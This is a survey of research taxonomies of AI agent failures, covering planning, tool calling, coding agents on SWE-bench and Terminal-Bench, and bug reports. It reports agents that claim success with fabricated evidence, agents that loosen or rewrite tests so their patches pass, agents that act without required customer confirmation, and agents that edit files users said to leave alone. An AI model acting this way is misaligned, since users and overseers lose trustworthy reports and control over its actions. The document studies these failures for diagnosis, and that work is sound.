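Planning can be isolated by experiment. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, ask a model for a plan and judge the plan without carrying it out. In "holistic" tasks the model writes the whole plan and its chain of tool calls in advance. In "step-wise" tasks it reads part of a trace, including earlier tool results, and chooses the next one to three actions. Another language model judges the answer and may assign several of six error types:

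- misunderstanding the goal;
- concluding too early or leaving out required subtasks;
- violating a constraint;
- faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite;
- misunderstanding what a tool does;
- inventing facts or intermediate results.

TRAIL would class most of these as reasoning errors. The benchmark counts them as planning errors because they occur in a plan.

The kind of planning also changes which errors appear. When GPT-5 wrote whole plans, 16.4% of them violated a constraint and 6.3% contained a logic error. When it chose only the next actions, the rates were 5.9% and 16.3%. "Weak at planning" can therefore refer to different problems even for the same model. A long plan gives a model more constraints to track, while choosing the next action depends more on reading the situation correctly.

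Changes outside the model also affect these errors. In one test by Sun and colleagues, adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones lowered GPT-5's accuracy on whole plans from 77.3% to 55.4%, but its accuracy on next actions only from 85.3% to 78.7%. The label "planning" is accurate because the error appears in the plan, but the easiest fix may be to shorten the list of tools.

### Functions, not components

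In most agents, one model writes the planning, reflection and action in a single text, so annotators have to decide which sentences to call planning and which to call reflection. Even in TRAIL's GAIA traces, where the manager and the search agent have different roles, both run on the same model and both make plans.

Comparing an agent's reflection to a module in conventional software is therefore misleading. A programmer can test and replace a faulty module on its own, but a new prompt, a different model or further training meant to improve an agent's reflection may also change its planning and actions.

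The labels also overlap because one mistake can appear in several functions. Qi and colleagues note that an agent may violate the same constraint when it plans, acts and checks its work. They therefore record the phase of each error separately from what the error contradicts, which can be the task's instructions, an earlier part of the trace or another statement in the same step. Annotators and software can check this second label more easily, and the group's tool discards any suspected error unless it can quote both the mistaken statement and the passage it contradicts. Errors that contradict the same passage count as one.

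Qi and colleagues labeled the critical errors in 486 failed runs by the phase in which they occurred and by what they contradicted. The phase hardly distinguished customer service from coding tasks, as 60.7% of critical errors in customer service and 57.1% in coding occurred during reasoning. What the errors contradicted differed more. In customer service, 52.4% contradicted the task and 46.3% the history, compared with 73.4% and 24.1% in coding. A coding team might therefore start by making requirements more prominent, while a customer service team might give equal attention to requirements and to how its agent uses what it has already learned.

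*TRACE* maps failures to abilities, such as tracking the state of a task, following policy and correcting oneself, rather than to modules. Its three categories are failures between action and plan, failures of monitoring and failures to evaluate the outcome. Because abilities don't imply separate parts, they describe a single model better. But a developer who can't retrain the model learns less from them about where to intervene.

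### When the attribution guides a repair

Attribution is most useful when it separates the model's errors from those of the software around it (the harness). Bi and colleagues distinguish information that was missing from the model's input from information that the model overlooked. A developer can tell which happened by reading the exact input at that step. If the harness had dropped the fact, the developer should change what the harness keeps, because instructing the model to "remember carefully" won't help. If the fact was there, putting it in a more prominent position or using a better model may help. AgentErrorTaxonomy's "retrieval failure" doesn't explicitly distinguish these two cases, although they need different repairs.

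Some errors point to a repair whatever their cause. Before the tool runs, the harness can reject a call that lacks a required argument, whether the agent forgot the argument or never knew about it. A check like this would have stopped step 6 of the shirt exchange, but not the false price note at step 5.

Labels for planning errors are useful when someone can check the plan. *PreFlect* (2026) collects error types from the plans, thoughts and actions in past traces, but accepts only errors that an agent could identify and fix right after writing a flawed plan. The agent then uses the list to review new plans. For example, an agent may keep requesting a website that returns "403 Forbidden" without planning an alternative. The refusal comes from the website and the repeated request is an action, but the agent can avoid the failure by planning another source. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence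 that such reviews help. On 400 tasks from two other benchmarks, refining plans with their error types improved execution for all three models they tried.

### When two modules fit equally well

Two labels can fit the same passage, and sometimes the choice between them doesn't change the fix. At step 2 of the shirt exchange, the planner left out the price condition, which could be over-simplification (a memory error) or constraint ignorance (a planning error). The condition was in the message the planner had just received, so the harness hadn't lost it. Under either label, the developer could have the planner forward the customer's exact words.

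The choice matters more at step 5 because the two possible errors have different fixes. The worker may have noted "same price" because it misread the stock tool's answer, which is a reflection error, or it may have read the answer correctly and recorded something else, which is a memory error. A clearer reply from the tool might prevent a misreading. If the worker recorded the price wrongly, the harness could copy it into the notes automatically. The trace contains only the tool's reply and the false note, so the developer can't tell from it which error occurred. The developer could rerun the exchange many times from step 4, changing one thing at a time, and compare how often the false note appears.

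*ProbeAgent* (2026) automates a similar idea, using explanations of observed failures to design new executable tests. For example, a file may be missing because a write failed or because the agent never tried to write it.

Other researchers avoid the ambiguity by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the run then failed. Its 18 error modes cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. Bi and colleagues built a smaller dataset in much the same way. These experiments show that the inserted error was enough to make the run fail, which annotators reading an ordinary trace can only infer. But the researchers still decide which module to blame when they choose what kind of error to insert, and the mix of planted errors may not match the mix that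 agents produce on their own.

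## Error categories in tool and function calling

Tool calling, also known as function calling, is the easiest part of an agent's work to inspect, because each call leaves a structured record of the request and the result. Software can reject some bad calls automatically, but detecting others requires knowing what the user wanted.

A tool's schema is a machine-readable description that lists the tool's name, its arguments, their types, and which are required. A schema checker compares a call with this description before the tool runs.

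### One tool call, from decision to retry

Suppose the shop in the shirt exchange stocks two large shirts. L1 costs the same as the customer's medium shirt, M1, and L2 costs 5 dollars more. The exchange tool in *τ-bench* requires four arguments, so the correct call looks like this:

```json
{"name": "exchange_delivered_order_items",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "#W100", "item_ids": ["M1"],
               "new_item_ids": ["L1"], "payment_method_id": "card_7"}}
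```

The table follows the call through its stages, with an example of each error and a means of detecting it.

| Stage | Error | Example | Detectable by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to call | Needed call never made | `{"tool_calls": []}` | Knowledge of the task |
| | Unneeded call | `{"name": "list_all_product_types"}` | Knowledge of the task |
| Choice of tool | Invented tool | `{"name": "swap_shirt"}` | Schema checker |
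| | Real tool, wrong purpose | `{"name": "return_delivered_order_items"}` | Knowledge of the task |
| Format | Malformed JSON | `{"order_id": "#W100"` | Parser |
| Argument names | Wrong name | `{"order": "#W100"}` | Schema checker |
| | Missing arguments | `{"order_id": "#W100"}` | Schema checker |
| Argument types | Text instead of a list | `{"item_ids": "M1"}` | Schema checker |
| Argument values | Nonexistent order | `{"order_id": "#W999"}` | The tool's own data |
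| | Existing but wrong item | `{"new_item_ids": ["L2"]}` | Knowledge of the task |
| Execution | Explicit error | `{"error": "service unavailable"}` | The error message |
| | Silent error | `{"price_difference": 0}` for L2 | A second source |
| Reading the result | Misread reply | `{"price_difference": 5}`, noted as "same price" | Comparing the note with the reply |
| Retry | Failed call repeated unchanged | `{"order_id": "#W100"}`, sent twice | Comparing the two calls |
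| | Completed call repeated | `{"error": "timeout"}`, then the same call | The order's record |

An agent can also make the right call too early. In the *τ-bench* shop, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before processing a return. But the benchmark's score depends on the final database and on what the agent tells the customer, so an agent that processes a return without asking can still pass.

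Some errors arise in the harness after the model has chosen an action. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes GUI agents whose parsers reject usable actions because of small differences in format. In another case, a web agent's harness passed on a call that contained a placeholder instead of the CAPTCHA text. The placeholder was a valid string, so type checking alone would not have stopped the call. A third fault is a missing precondition, as when the desktop agent Surf issued terminal commands before any terminal window was open.

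Schema checks also do little for tools that accept free text. A database tool that takes a query as a string will accept `{"query": "SELECT prize FROM shirts"}` even if the table has no `prize` column. The database then rejects the query, but it would accept one that names an existing column with the wrong figure in it. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) puts malformed queries, wrong column names and invented tools under one label, "accuracy". Its other two labels for tool use cover critical calls that the agent never makes and wrong sequences of tools.

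A tool's code can catch some errors that its schema misses. In *τ-bench*, the exchange tool rejects an unknown order, an order that hasn't been delivered, and an exchange with unequal numbers of old and new items. But the airline tools don't enforce every rule. The agent has to work out how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the booking tool doesn't check that number against the baggage policy.

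*Tools Fail* (2024) distinguishes tool errors that come with an error message from those that don't. Harnesses can act on an error message, and Deshpande and colleagues sort these messages by cause, such as rate limits or failed authentication. Empty results are harder to classify. Bi and colleagues count them as execution failures, but an empty result is correct when an agent searches for a shirt that the shop doesn't sell.

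Recovering from a mistaken tool call is a separate skill from making a correct one. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) tested how models continue after such a mistake and found that some recognised and corrected it, but most performed poorly.

### Benchmarks that score the call

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compares single calls with reference answers. Its checker looks for errors in this order: output that doesn't parse, a wrong function name, a missing or unexpected parameter, an argument of the wrong type, and an argument with the wrong value. Separate questions test whether the model correctly decides to call a function, including some for which no available function is suitable.

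BFCL can detect a wrong value only because people listed the acceptable values in advance. Its later tests cover whole conversations. According to *CRITICTOOL*, the third version has 200 basic multi-step tasks and 800 more that add complications.

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), first released as SpecTool, defines seven error patterns and tests for them with 150 queries. It compares each run with several acceptable solutions written by people, so a model doesn't lose points for taking a different valid route. Each score below is the share of calls without the error, so higher is better. All three models are old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

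| Pattern | Meaning | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient API calls | Leaves part of the request undone | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Repeated API calls | Makes the same call again | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Incorrect argument value | Wrong value, or a required argument missing | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Incorrect argument name | Invents an argument | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Incorrect argument type | For example, text instead of a true/false value | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
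| Incorrect function name | Invents a tool | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Invalid format | Output that software can't parse | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 and GPT-4o did worst on insufficient calls. Kokane and colleagues say this happened because the models answered only the first question in a query or picked a tool with a similar name that ignored one of the conditions. The small Mistral model did worst on values and format, partly because it ignored required arguments.

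ToolScan's software checks the format, the function name, and the names and types of arguments before each call runs, and returns feedback on what to correct. Models had higher success rates with this feedback, and often repeated the same mistake without it. The feedback doesn't cover wrong argument values, such as when one model requested workplace jokes for a user who wanted jokes about food.

The pattern "incorrect argument value" combines missing arguments, which a schema checker can find, with errors such as a wrong joke category, which it can't. *ToolMATH* (2026) classifies a missing argument as a formatting error, while *TTPA* (2025) groups it with wrong types and wrong values as a parameter error.

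### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* examines failures over a whole conversation. The researchers ran GPT-4o once on each of the 115 shop tasks, and 40 runs failed. They read all 40 by hand and traced four to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions. The other 36 were the agent's failures:

- Wrong argument or wrong information, 55%. In one run, the customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with an AC adapter, and the agent chose the wrong one from the inventory. The category also includes giving the customer a wrong total or leaving out a tracking number.
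- Wrong decision, 25%. The agent made the wrong type of call because it misunderstood or overlooked a shop rule.
- Partial resolution, 19%. The agent handled only part of a compound request, for instance by checking one order when the customer wanted the address corrected in all of them.

With only 36 cases, these shares amount to about 20, 9 and 7 runs. They show few problems with the form of calls, even for a model from 2024. GPT-4o still invented identifiers, making 0.46 calls per task that referred to a nonexistent user, product, order or item, compared with 2.08 for GPT-3.5.

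*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sorts failures on *τ-bench* and similar tests into four classes: violating a policy, retrieving the wrong information from complex tool outputs, misinterpreting the context or hallucinating, and stopping before the request is complete. There is no separate class for malformed tool calls.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of the same type, uses a judging model to decide whether the agent, the simulated user or the harness caused a failure. The judge can also return "uncertain". If a tool returned an error, the judge must compare the message with the arguments the agent sent, so a rejected order number counts against the agent only if the agent got it wrong.

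### Aegis and the first failed subtask

*Aegis* looks at how agents gather and use information from their tools. For the study, researchers at the University of Toronto and the University of Waterloo collected 142 failed traces, with 3,656 turns in total, from tasks involving airline bookings, shop orders, a file system, medical records and customer relationship management. The traces came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, so the results describe models from 2025.

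To locate the first subtask that went wrong, the researchers start with one subtask per tool call and split any call that involves more than one logical operation. For example, changing a flight becomes two subtasks: judging whether the airline's rules allow the change, and making the change. This gives a wrong judgement and a badly executed change different labels, even though both appear at the same call in the trace.

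The table gives the counts for GPT-4.1, which failed 53 of 150 tasks.

| Group | Failure mode | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | State-space navigation | Doesn't find all the data it needs | 13 |
| | State awareness | Loses track of where it is, such as the current directory | 3 |
| Exploitation | Tool output processing | Has the data but compares, calculates, selects or sorts wrongly | 14 |
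| | Domain rule violation | Takes a forbidden action or refuses an allowed one | 4 |
| | User instruction following | Departs from a specific request | 7 |
| Resource exhaustion | | Runs out of turns or tokens | 12 |

The most common failure is in reading results. When the researchers gave the model only the information needed for an operation it had got wrong, such as averaging a list of times, it consistently answered correctly. They conclude that the other material in the agent's input had distracted it.

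Ten of the 13 navigation failures came from medical records. The tool for reading records returned only part of a patient's history by default, and the agent often didn't realise that more existed. The calls would have passed every schema check, and the tool worked as designed.

*Aegis* has no failure mode for malformed calls, partly because its labelling rule does not count a subtask as failed when an agent leaves out an argument, gets an error message and fixes the call. Its resource exhaustion mode depends on the limit the researchers chose, 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task.

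### Which errors dominate in recent models

Most studies from 2026 find that well-formed calls with the wrong content, and needed calls that agents never make, cause more trouble than malformed calls. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It tests agents in ten service domains with simulated customers who may be angry, anxious or sad. Its scheme distinguishes a "schema error" (an invalid tool name, missing arguments or wrong types) from "wrong arguments" (a valid tool with incorrect values). A judging model found at least one fault in 6,961 failed runs.

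| Category | Fault types | Share of faults, by domain |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or extra action | Missed, extra or repeated action; wrong order | 25–36% |
| Incomplete resolution | Misread intent, early stop | 20–29% |
| Wrong tool call | Wrong arguments, schema error | 14–27% |
| Integrity | Hallucination, contradiction, revealing information too early | Up to 23.8% |
| Policy and interaction | Policy breach, friction, emotional neglect, needless transfer | 4–10% |

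Misread intent, which includes misunderstanding a tool's reply, was the most frequent single fault at 15.9%. Wrong arguments made up 12.9%. Schema errors peaked at 9.8% in banking, where wrong arguments were still more common at 17.2%. Six of the eight models behind these figures have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models probably make even fewer schema errors.

In *UniACE*, "reasoning deficit" was the largest error category for three of four models from 2025, with 52.1% of labels for Gemini-3-Flash, 49.2% for GPT-5-mini and 71.6% for Qwen3-235B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, output that the harness couldn't parse came first at 37.8%, ahead of reasoning at 31.8%. Malformed or nonexistent tool calls also accounted for 12.9% of GPT-5-mini's labels and 13.6% of Qwen3's, although modern models have built-in support for function calling.

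The harness affects the share of errors in each category. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5-Turbo originally scored 36.7% when it had to write its actions as text, and 63.3% with UniACE's structured interface. Judging by the traces, most of the gain seems to come from fewer parsing failures. A high share of format errors may therefore reflect a poor match between model and harness, which a developer can fix without a better model.

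The types of failure also vary with model capability. In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for agents, wrong output was the largest category of failure for the stronger models. Weaker models produced more malformed actions and reached the step limit more often.

*TRACE* covers about 10,000 trajectories from four benchmarks: *τ²-bench* for customer service, the fourth version of BFCL, the household simulation ALFWorld, and the tool-use test ACEBench. Its seven models range from GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi-K2.5 to Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. It finds that some failure patterns recur across benchmarks and model families, and attributes them to missing abilities. This supports the view that the main problems go beyond the syntax of one interface. But its three broad categories don't separate malformed calls from well-formed wrong ones, so they can't show how much more common the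 well-formed errors are.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, reports substantial progress in single-turn tool use but finds that strong results on individual subtasks don't reliably carry over to whole tasks. This fits the findings on conversations, where an agent can write each of its calls correctly and still omit one it needed.

Errors that depend on the task are also harder to label. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on real tool servers, has four failure modes for tool calls and seven "cognitive" ones. Its judging model receives a verified reference trajectory to identify the evidence that would have answered the question. The judge must not penalise an agent for using different tools or a different order if it obtained the same evidence. An online shop has no such reference for a new customer's request. Its harness can block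 a call with a missing argument, but to catch an exchange for L2 it would have to ask the customer to confirm the new price.

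## How coding agents fail when resolving software issues

The best-known benchmark for software repair by agents is SWE-bench, which contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a report of the problem, called an issue, and the project's repository, which holds all of its code as it stood when the issue was reported. It has to find the faulty code, edit it and submit the edits as a patch. The benchmark then applies the patch and runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. The agent succeeds only if all the relevant tests pass.

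SWE-bench also stores the fix that the project's developers wrote. Annotators can compare it with a failed patch to see whether the agent edited the wrong file or made only some of the necessary changes.

### SWE-agent's categories

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harness with simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 18% of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. The researchers then defined nine failure categories and used GPT-4o to assign each of 248 unresolved runs to one of them.

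In 52.0% of these runs, the implementation was incorrect or fixed too narrow a version of the problem. Another 23.4% involved "cascading failed edits", in which one bad edit led to more.

The second category depends heavily on the editing tool. SWE-agent's editor checked each edit for syntax errors and rejected invalid ones. On the full benchmark, 51.7% of runs had at least one rejected edit. An agent had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit when it first tried, but only a 57.2% chance after one rejection. When Yang and colleagues removed the syntax check, the success rate on the 300 tasks fell from 18.0% to 15.0%. As with format errors in tool calls, a developer could reduce these failures by changing the harness.

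### Localisation, repair and validation

The label "incorrect implementation" describes the patch but not how the agent arrived at it. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, by researchers mostly at Beihang University, divides issue solving into three phases and labels the failures in each. The researchers used published runs of three tools on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had checked for clear descriptions and valid tests. All three tools used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the comparison is mainly between their designs. OpenHands and Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of locating the fault, writing a patch and validating it. Their success rates were similar, at 53.0% for OpenHands, 49.0% for Tools + Claude and 50.8% for Agentless.

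At least one tool failed on 329 of the 500 issues, and the researchers drew a random sample of 150 of these. They state a margin of error of 5 percentage points, although the usual formula gives about 6 for a sample of this size. In a pilot, two annotators independently open-coded 50 OpenHands traces and arrived at nine categories. Four annotators then labelled the 150 issues, two working separately on each. They could propose new categories but needed none, even for the two tools left out of the pilot. The work took about 720 person-hours and produced 342 labelled failures, which the researchers divided further into 25 subcategories.

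| Phase | Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Misleading issue | The tool looks where the report wrongly suggests | It changed how scikit-learn wraps its output, but the fault was in how the library converted its input |
| | Superficial matching | The tool follows keywords, sample code or an error message instead of tracing the fault | It patched the SymPy function that crashed, not the caller that had passed it empty data |
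| Repair | Strategy defect | The planned fix is too narrow, evasive or redundant | It caught a Django error and ignored it |
| | Implementation defect | The plan is sound but the code is wrong | It passed security settings to a database client as command-line arguments, but the client reads them from environment variables |
| | Incomplete repair | The tool changes only some of the code that needs it | It changes a class but not the parent class that it depends on |
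| | Issue interference | The tool adopts the report's proposed fix without checking it | It fixed one SymPy expression and broke others |
| Iteration and validation | Reproduction or verification failure | The tool can't run the tests, tests too little or misreads the result | It checks that a program produces a plot, not what the plot shows |
| | Iteration anomaly | The tool repeats similar edits, jumps between unrelated plans or alters a test to suit its patch | It rewrote its own test script after its Django patch failed |
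| | Context amnesia | The tool forgets its goal or its earlier edits | It tries to replace text that it has already changed |

Misleading issues and issue interference both come from a reporter's bad advice. The researchers separate them by whether the advice led the tool to the wrong place or to the wrong change.

The tools failed in different phases. Of the issues that Agentless failed to resolve, 51.3% involved a localisation error. Agentless can't return to an earlier stage, so a wrong location usually undermines all the later ones. The two agents, OpenHands and Tools + Claude, can search again, but they often got stuck while testing and revising. Iteration and validation failures occurred in 49.1% of the issues that OpenHands failed to resolve and 51.7% of those that Tools + Claude failed to resolve. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds of interaction, but needed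 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed runs.

Task difficulty also affected where the agents failed. Iteration and validation accounted for 27% of OpenHands's failures on easy tasks and 64% on hard ones, though the 64% figure is uncertain because the sample contained only 20 hard issues. On easy tasks, localisation accounted for 41% of its failures.

The annotators attributed about 65% of the failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment. One mistake can lead to several labels. For example, an agent that keeps revising the wrong file shows both a localisation failure and an iteration anomaly.

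### From the first error to a visible failure

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded when each failure began and when it became visible. They used runs from Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks through a command line. The tasks go beyond bug repair to work such as setting up a shared folder with the right permissions.

The researchers combined three harnesses with seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To compare the 21 combinations fairly, they kept 89 tasks. This left 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total; 610 runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited evidence for them. Two people then independently read each failed trace in full, checked the evidence and decided the final labels. The researchers reported high agreement between the two, though both had started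 from the same draft.

For each failed run, the annotators marked up to three steps:

- the *decisive error*, which determined the eventual failure and need not be the first mistake;
- *lock-in*, the point after which the agent never recovered;
- the *first observable sign* that something was wrong.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, it was building the site in the wrong directory. The first error message came at step 23, when Git reported that the directory wasn't a repository.

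The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first observable sign at about step 16. Within a run, the median gap between error and lock-in was only one step, although the separate medians are about five steps apart. The gap varied widely, as 39.1% of the errors locked in immediately while 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in is judged in hindsight. It means that the agent didn't recover in that run, and only replaying the run from that step could show whether it might have.

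The annotators also gave each decisive error one root cause.

| Group | Root cause | Meaning | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, 57.9% | False premise | Acts on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| | Output misreading | Misinterprets a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| | Ignored signal | Continues despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
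| | Premature action | Acts before making basic checks | 3.7% |
| Competence, 32.8% | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| | Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable approach but carries it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment, 9.4% | Environment blocker | An outside obstacle stops the work | 8.8% |
| | Other | Fits no other category | 0.6% |

In an epistemic error, the agent has the information it needs, or could easily get it, but doesn't use it properly. This was the largest group in all 21 combinations, with shares from 44% to 80%. That result is more reliable than the subcategories within the group, because an error can fit more than one. Zhao and colleagues' main example of a false premise is an agent that read "sudo: not found", meaning a program was missing, and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder. It created the folder elsewhere,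 checked the permissions there and found them correct. This error could just as well be classified as "output misreading".

Most agents kept working after lock-in. The table gives the main behaviour in each failed run and its share of all steps after that point.

| Behaviour after lock-in | Failed runs | Wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
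| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |

Fabricated success occurred in 26% of failures, including runs where it wasn't the main behaviour. In 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in, so a developer who treated the fabrication as the cause would usually miss the error that had already made the run fail.

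Errors alone didn't distinguish failed runs from successful ones, since agents made and recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. Error signals were about equally common in both groups, but agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Timing may explain part of the difference, because many failed runs became unrecoverable before any signal appeared.

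To test whether software could catch these errors earlier, Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs and judge whether each had passed lock-in. Given only the task's name, the model detected 18.2% of the runs that had passed it. Given the task's requirements as well, it detected 28.8%, and its detection rate for neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22%. An observer can sometimes recognise a loop from the agent's behaviour alone, but needs to know the requirements to notice that the agent has left one out.

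### Harbor-Index's rubrics

Each of the previous schemes comes from one benchmark. Harbor is a framework for running the same agents on many benchmarks. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight models on 54 benchmarks, then selected 82 difficult tasks as a smaller test called Harbor-Index.

The researchers' failure rubrics are yes-or-no tests with written definitions and exclusions. Claude Opus 4.7 read a sample of failed traces from every benchmark and described the root cause of each in one sentence. The researchers grouped similar descriptions to produce 18 candidate rubrics. Two panels of three annotators applied them to 182 failed runs, and the researchers dropped the six on which the panels agreed too little.

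Several of the remaining rubrics suit coding particularly well. *Wrong target or layer* applies when an edit can't affect the behaviour under test. For example, an agent might change a website's global stylesheet when the component sets its own styles. *Algorithmic bug* applies when the approach is defensible but has a specific defect. The annotator must quote the faulty line or a test result that identifies the defect, because a failed run alone doesn't prove that there is one.

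Three other rubrics distinguish how well the agent had checked its work before finishing:

- *Unverified claim*: the agent ran no substantive check although one was available.
- *False success claim*: the agent's own check passed, but the benchmark's tests failed.
- *Hidden-test regression*: tests supplied with the task passed, but the hidden tests failed.

The third name is slightly misleading because the patch may not have broken anything that worked before. The distinction is useful because each category suggests a different remedy. An agent that ran no check needs to run one, while an agent whose supplied tests passed may need to write better tests.

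Gemini 3.1 Pro applied the rubrics to about 6,000 failed runs on hard tasks by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model ran in its maker's harness and in a common one, Terminus-2. Wrong factual answers were the most common failure, at 23% to 27% depending on the model and harness, partly because many of the benchmarks ask questions instead of requiring code. Algorithmic bugs occurred in 15% to 23% of runs, although Gemini's labels matched the human labels less well on this rubric. Hidden-test regressions occurred in 5% to 10% of runs.

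Syntax and language errors occurred in at most 1.4% of runs, though two years earlier they had been a frequent cause of SWE-agent's rejected edits. The tasks and tools differ too much for an exact comparison, but the main difficulty has moved from writing valid code to writing correct code.

Time limits also matter more than some other studies suggest. Shi and colleagues gave the final 82 tasks to nine models, and 453 of the 1,259 failures were timeouts without an answer. Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out, so their percentages describe only runs that finished.

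### Labels that general schemes lack

General taxonomies of agent failures have labels for failing to find information, such as "poor information retrieval" in TRAIL. But a coding agent can find relevant code and still edit the wrong part. Taxonomies for coding agents therefore need a separate label for failed fault localisation, and annotators need to know where the fault was.

An incomplete fix also differs from MAST's "premature termination". A patch may solve the reported case, pass the agent's tests and still miss other code with the same fault. For example, one agent made Django's password-reset links expire when a user's email address changed, but assumed every project stores the address in a field called "email". The correct fix looked up the field's name.

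The developers' patch helps annotators recognise missing edits, but other patches can also be valid. Among the issues Agentless resolved, the Beihang group found 13 that developers had fixed by editing several files. Agentless passed the tests for 12 of these by editing just one file. An annotator who treated every missing edit as an incomplete repair would have labelled those working patches as failures.

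The third addition concerns agents that misuse tests. An agent that loosens a test until its patch passes removes the evidence that the patch was wrong. The Beihang group calls this "validation retreat" and places it under iteration anomalies. It differs from MAST's "incorrect verification", which covers inadequate checks. In one Django run, the agent justified changing the test by claiming that the new version would "better match real Django usage".

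### When the benchmark is wrong

Tests can also reject a correct patch. Shi and colleagues had human reviewers audit the hardest tasks that survived an automated quality check, and the reviewers rejected roughly a third as broken. On one task about the automation tool Ansible, from a harder collection of software tasks called SWE-bench Pro, most agents passed 162 of the 168 tests. The other six tests required a data format that the task description never mentioned. On another benchmark, 14 runs by five combinations of model and harness failed with identical output because the tests imported the new code from a location that the instructions didn't give.

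Identical failures by otherwise capable agents suggest that a task may be broken, but they don't prove it. Shi and colleagues' reviewers also compared the tests with the instructions. If a test enforced a requirement that the agent couldn't have known, they repaired or removed the task.

The other studies had less protection against faulty tasks. Yang and colleagues used tasks from the original SWE-bench, which OpenAI later found to include unclear issues and misleading tests, so some of the implementations they labeled incorrect may have been valid. The Beihang group relied on the professional checks behind SWE-bench Verified and had no label for a faulty test. Zhao and colleagues had a label for obstacles in the environment, but not for tests that check unstated requirements. Their annotators could have recorded the resulting failures as specification neglect or a false premise.

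The failure counts from Shi and colleagues probably also include some failures caused by the benchmarks rather than the agents. One of their candidate rubrics, *specification-verification mismatch*, covered reasonable answers that failed because of an unstated requirement. One panel applied it to 16 runs and the other to 34, and the researchers dropped it for poor agreement. The definition of hidden-test regression still excludes such runs, but the judge no longer has a label for them. The roughly 6,000 runs also come from the larger pool of hard tasks, which the human reviewers hadn't yet cleaned.

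Blame is harder to assign when an issue contains bad advice. The reporter of the scikit-learn bug proposed a detailed but wrong solution, and the Beihang group blamed the tool for following it. That is reasonable if the tool's job includes diagnosing the fault, since real users often misdiagnose bugs. It would be unfair if the instructions had told the tool to implement the proposal.

Tests can be too weak as well as too strict. Shi and colleagues also looked for tasks that an agent could pass without solving, and cite earlier audits that traced many SWE-bench successes to leaked answers, memorisation or weak tests. A taxonomy built only from failed runs leaves out these false successes.

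## Categories drawn from bug reports and user complaints

Benchmarks also miss problems that their tests don't check for. A coding agent that passes every hidden test but rewrites files the user told it to leave alone still counts as a success. Developers and users record such problems in bug reports, forum posts and news stories, and in 2026 several groups built failure taxonomies from these records.

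Categories drawn from bug reports and user complaints differ from those of MAST or TRAIL partly because each source contains different failures. Benchmarks cover only tasks whose answers can be checked. Developers file bug reports when they notice a fault and think somebody could fix it, and users complain when they mind what happened enough to write about it.

### One symptom, three possible sources

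Li and colleagues applied one set of labels to 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub. Their taxonomy has 65 failure types in 16 families. Besides a type, each record receives three labels:

- *Responsibility*: the agent, outside conditions, or both.
- *Workflow stage*: the model's training, understanding the goal, planning, carrying out the work, or composing the final answer.
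- *Capability*: perception, learning, reasoning, acting on the environment, self-regulation, or interaction with people and other agents.

The failed tool calls described earlier all have the same stage (carrying out the work) and capability (acting), so they differ only in responsibility and type. An invented argument is "tool misuse" by the agent, an outage is an "external API/tool failure" with an outside cause, and a malformed reply that the agent didn't check is caused by both the agent and something outside it.

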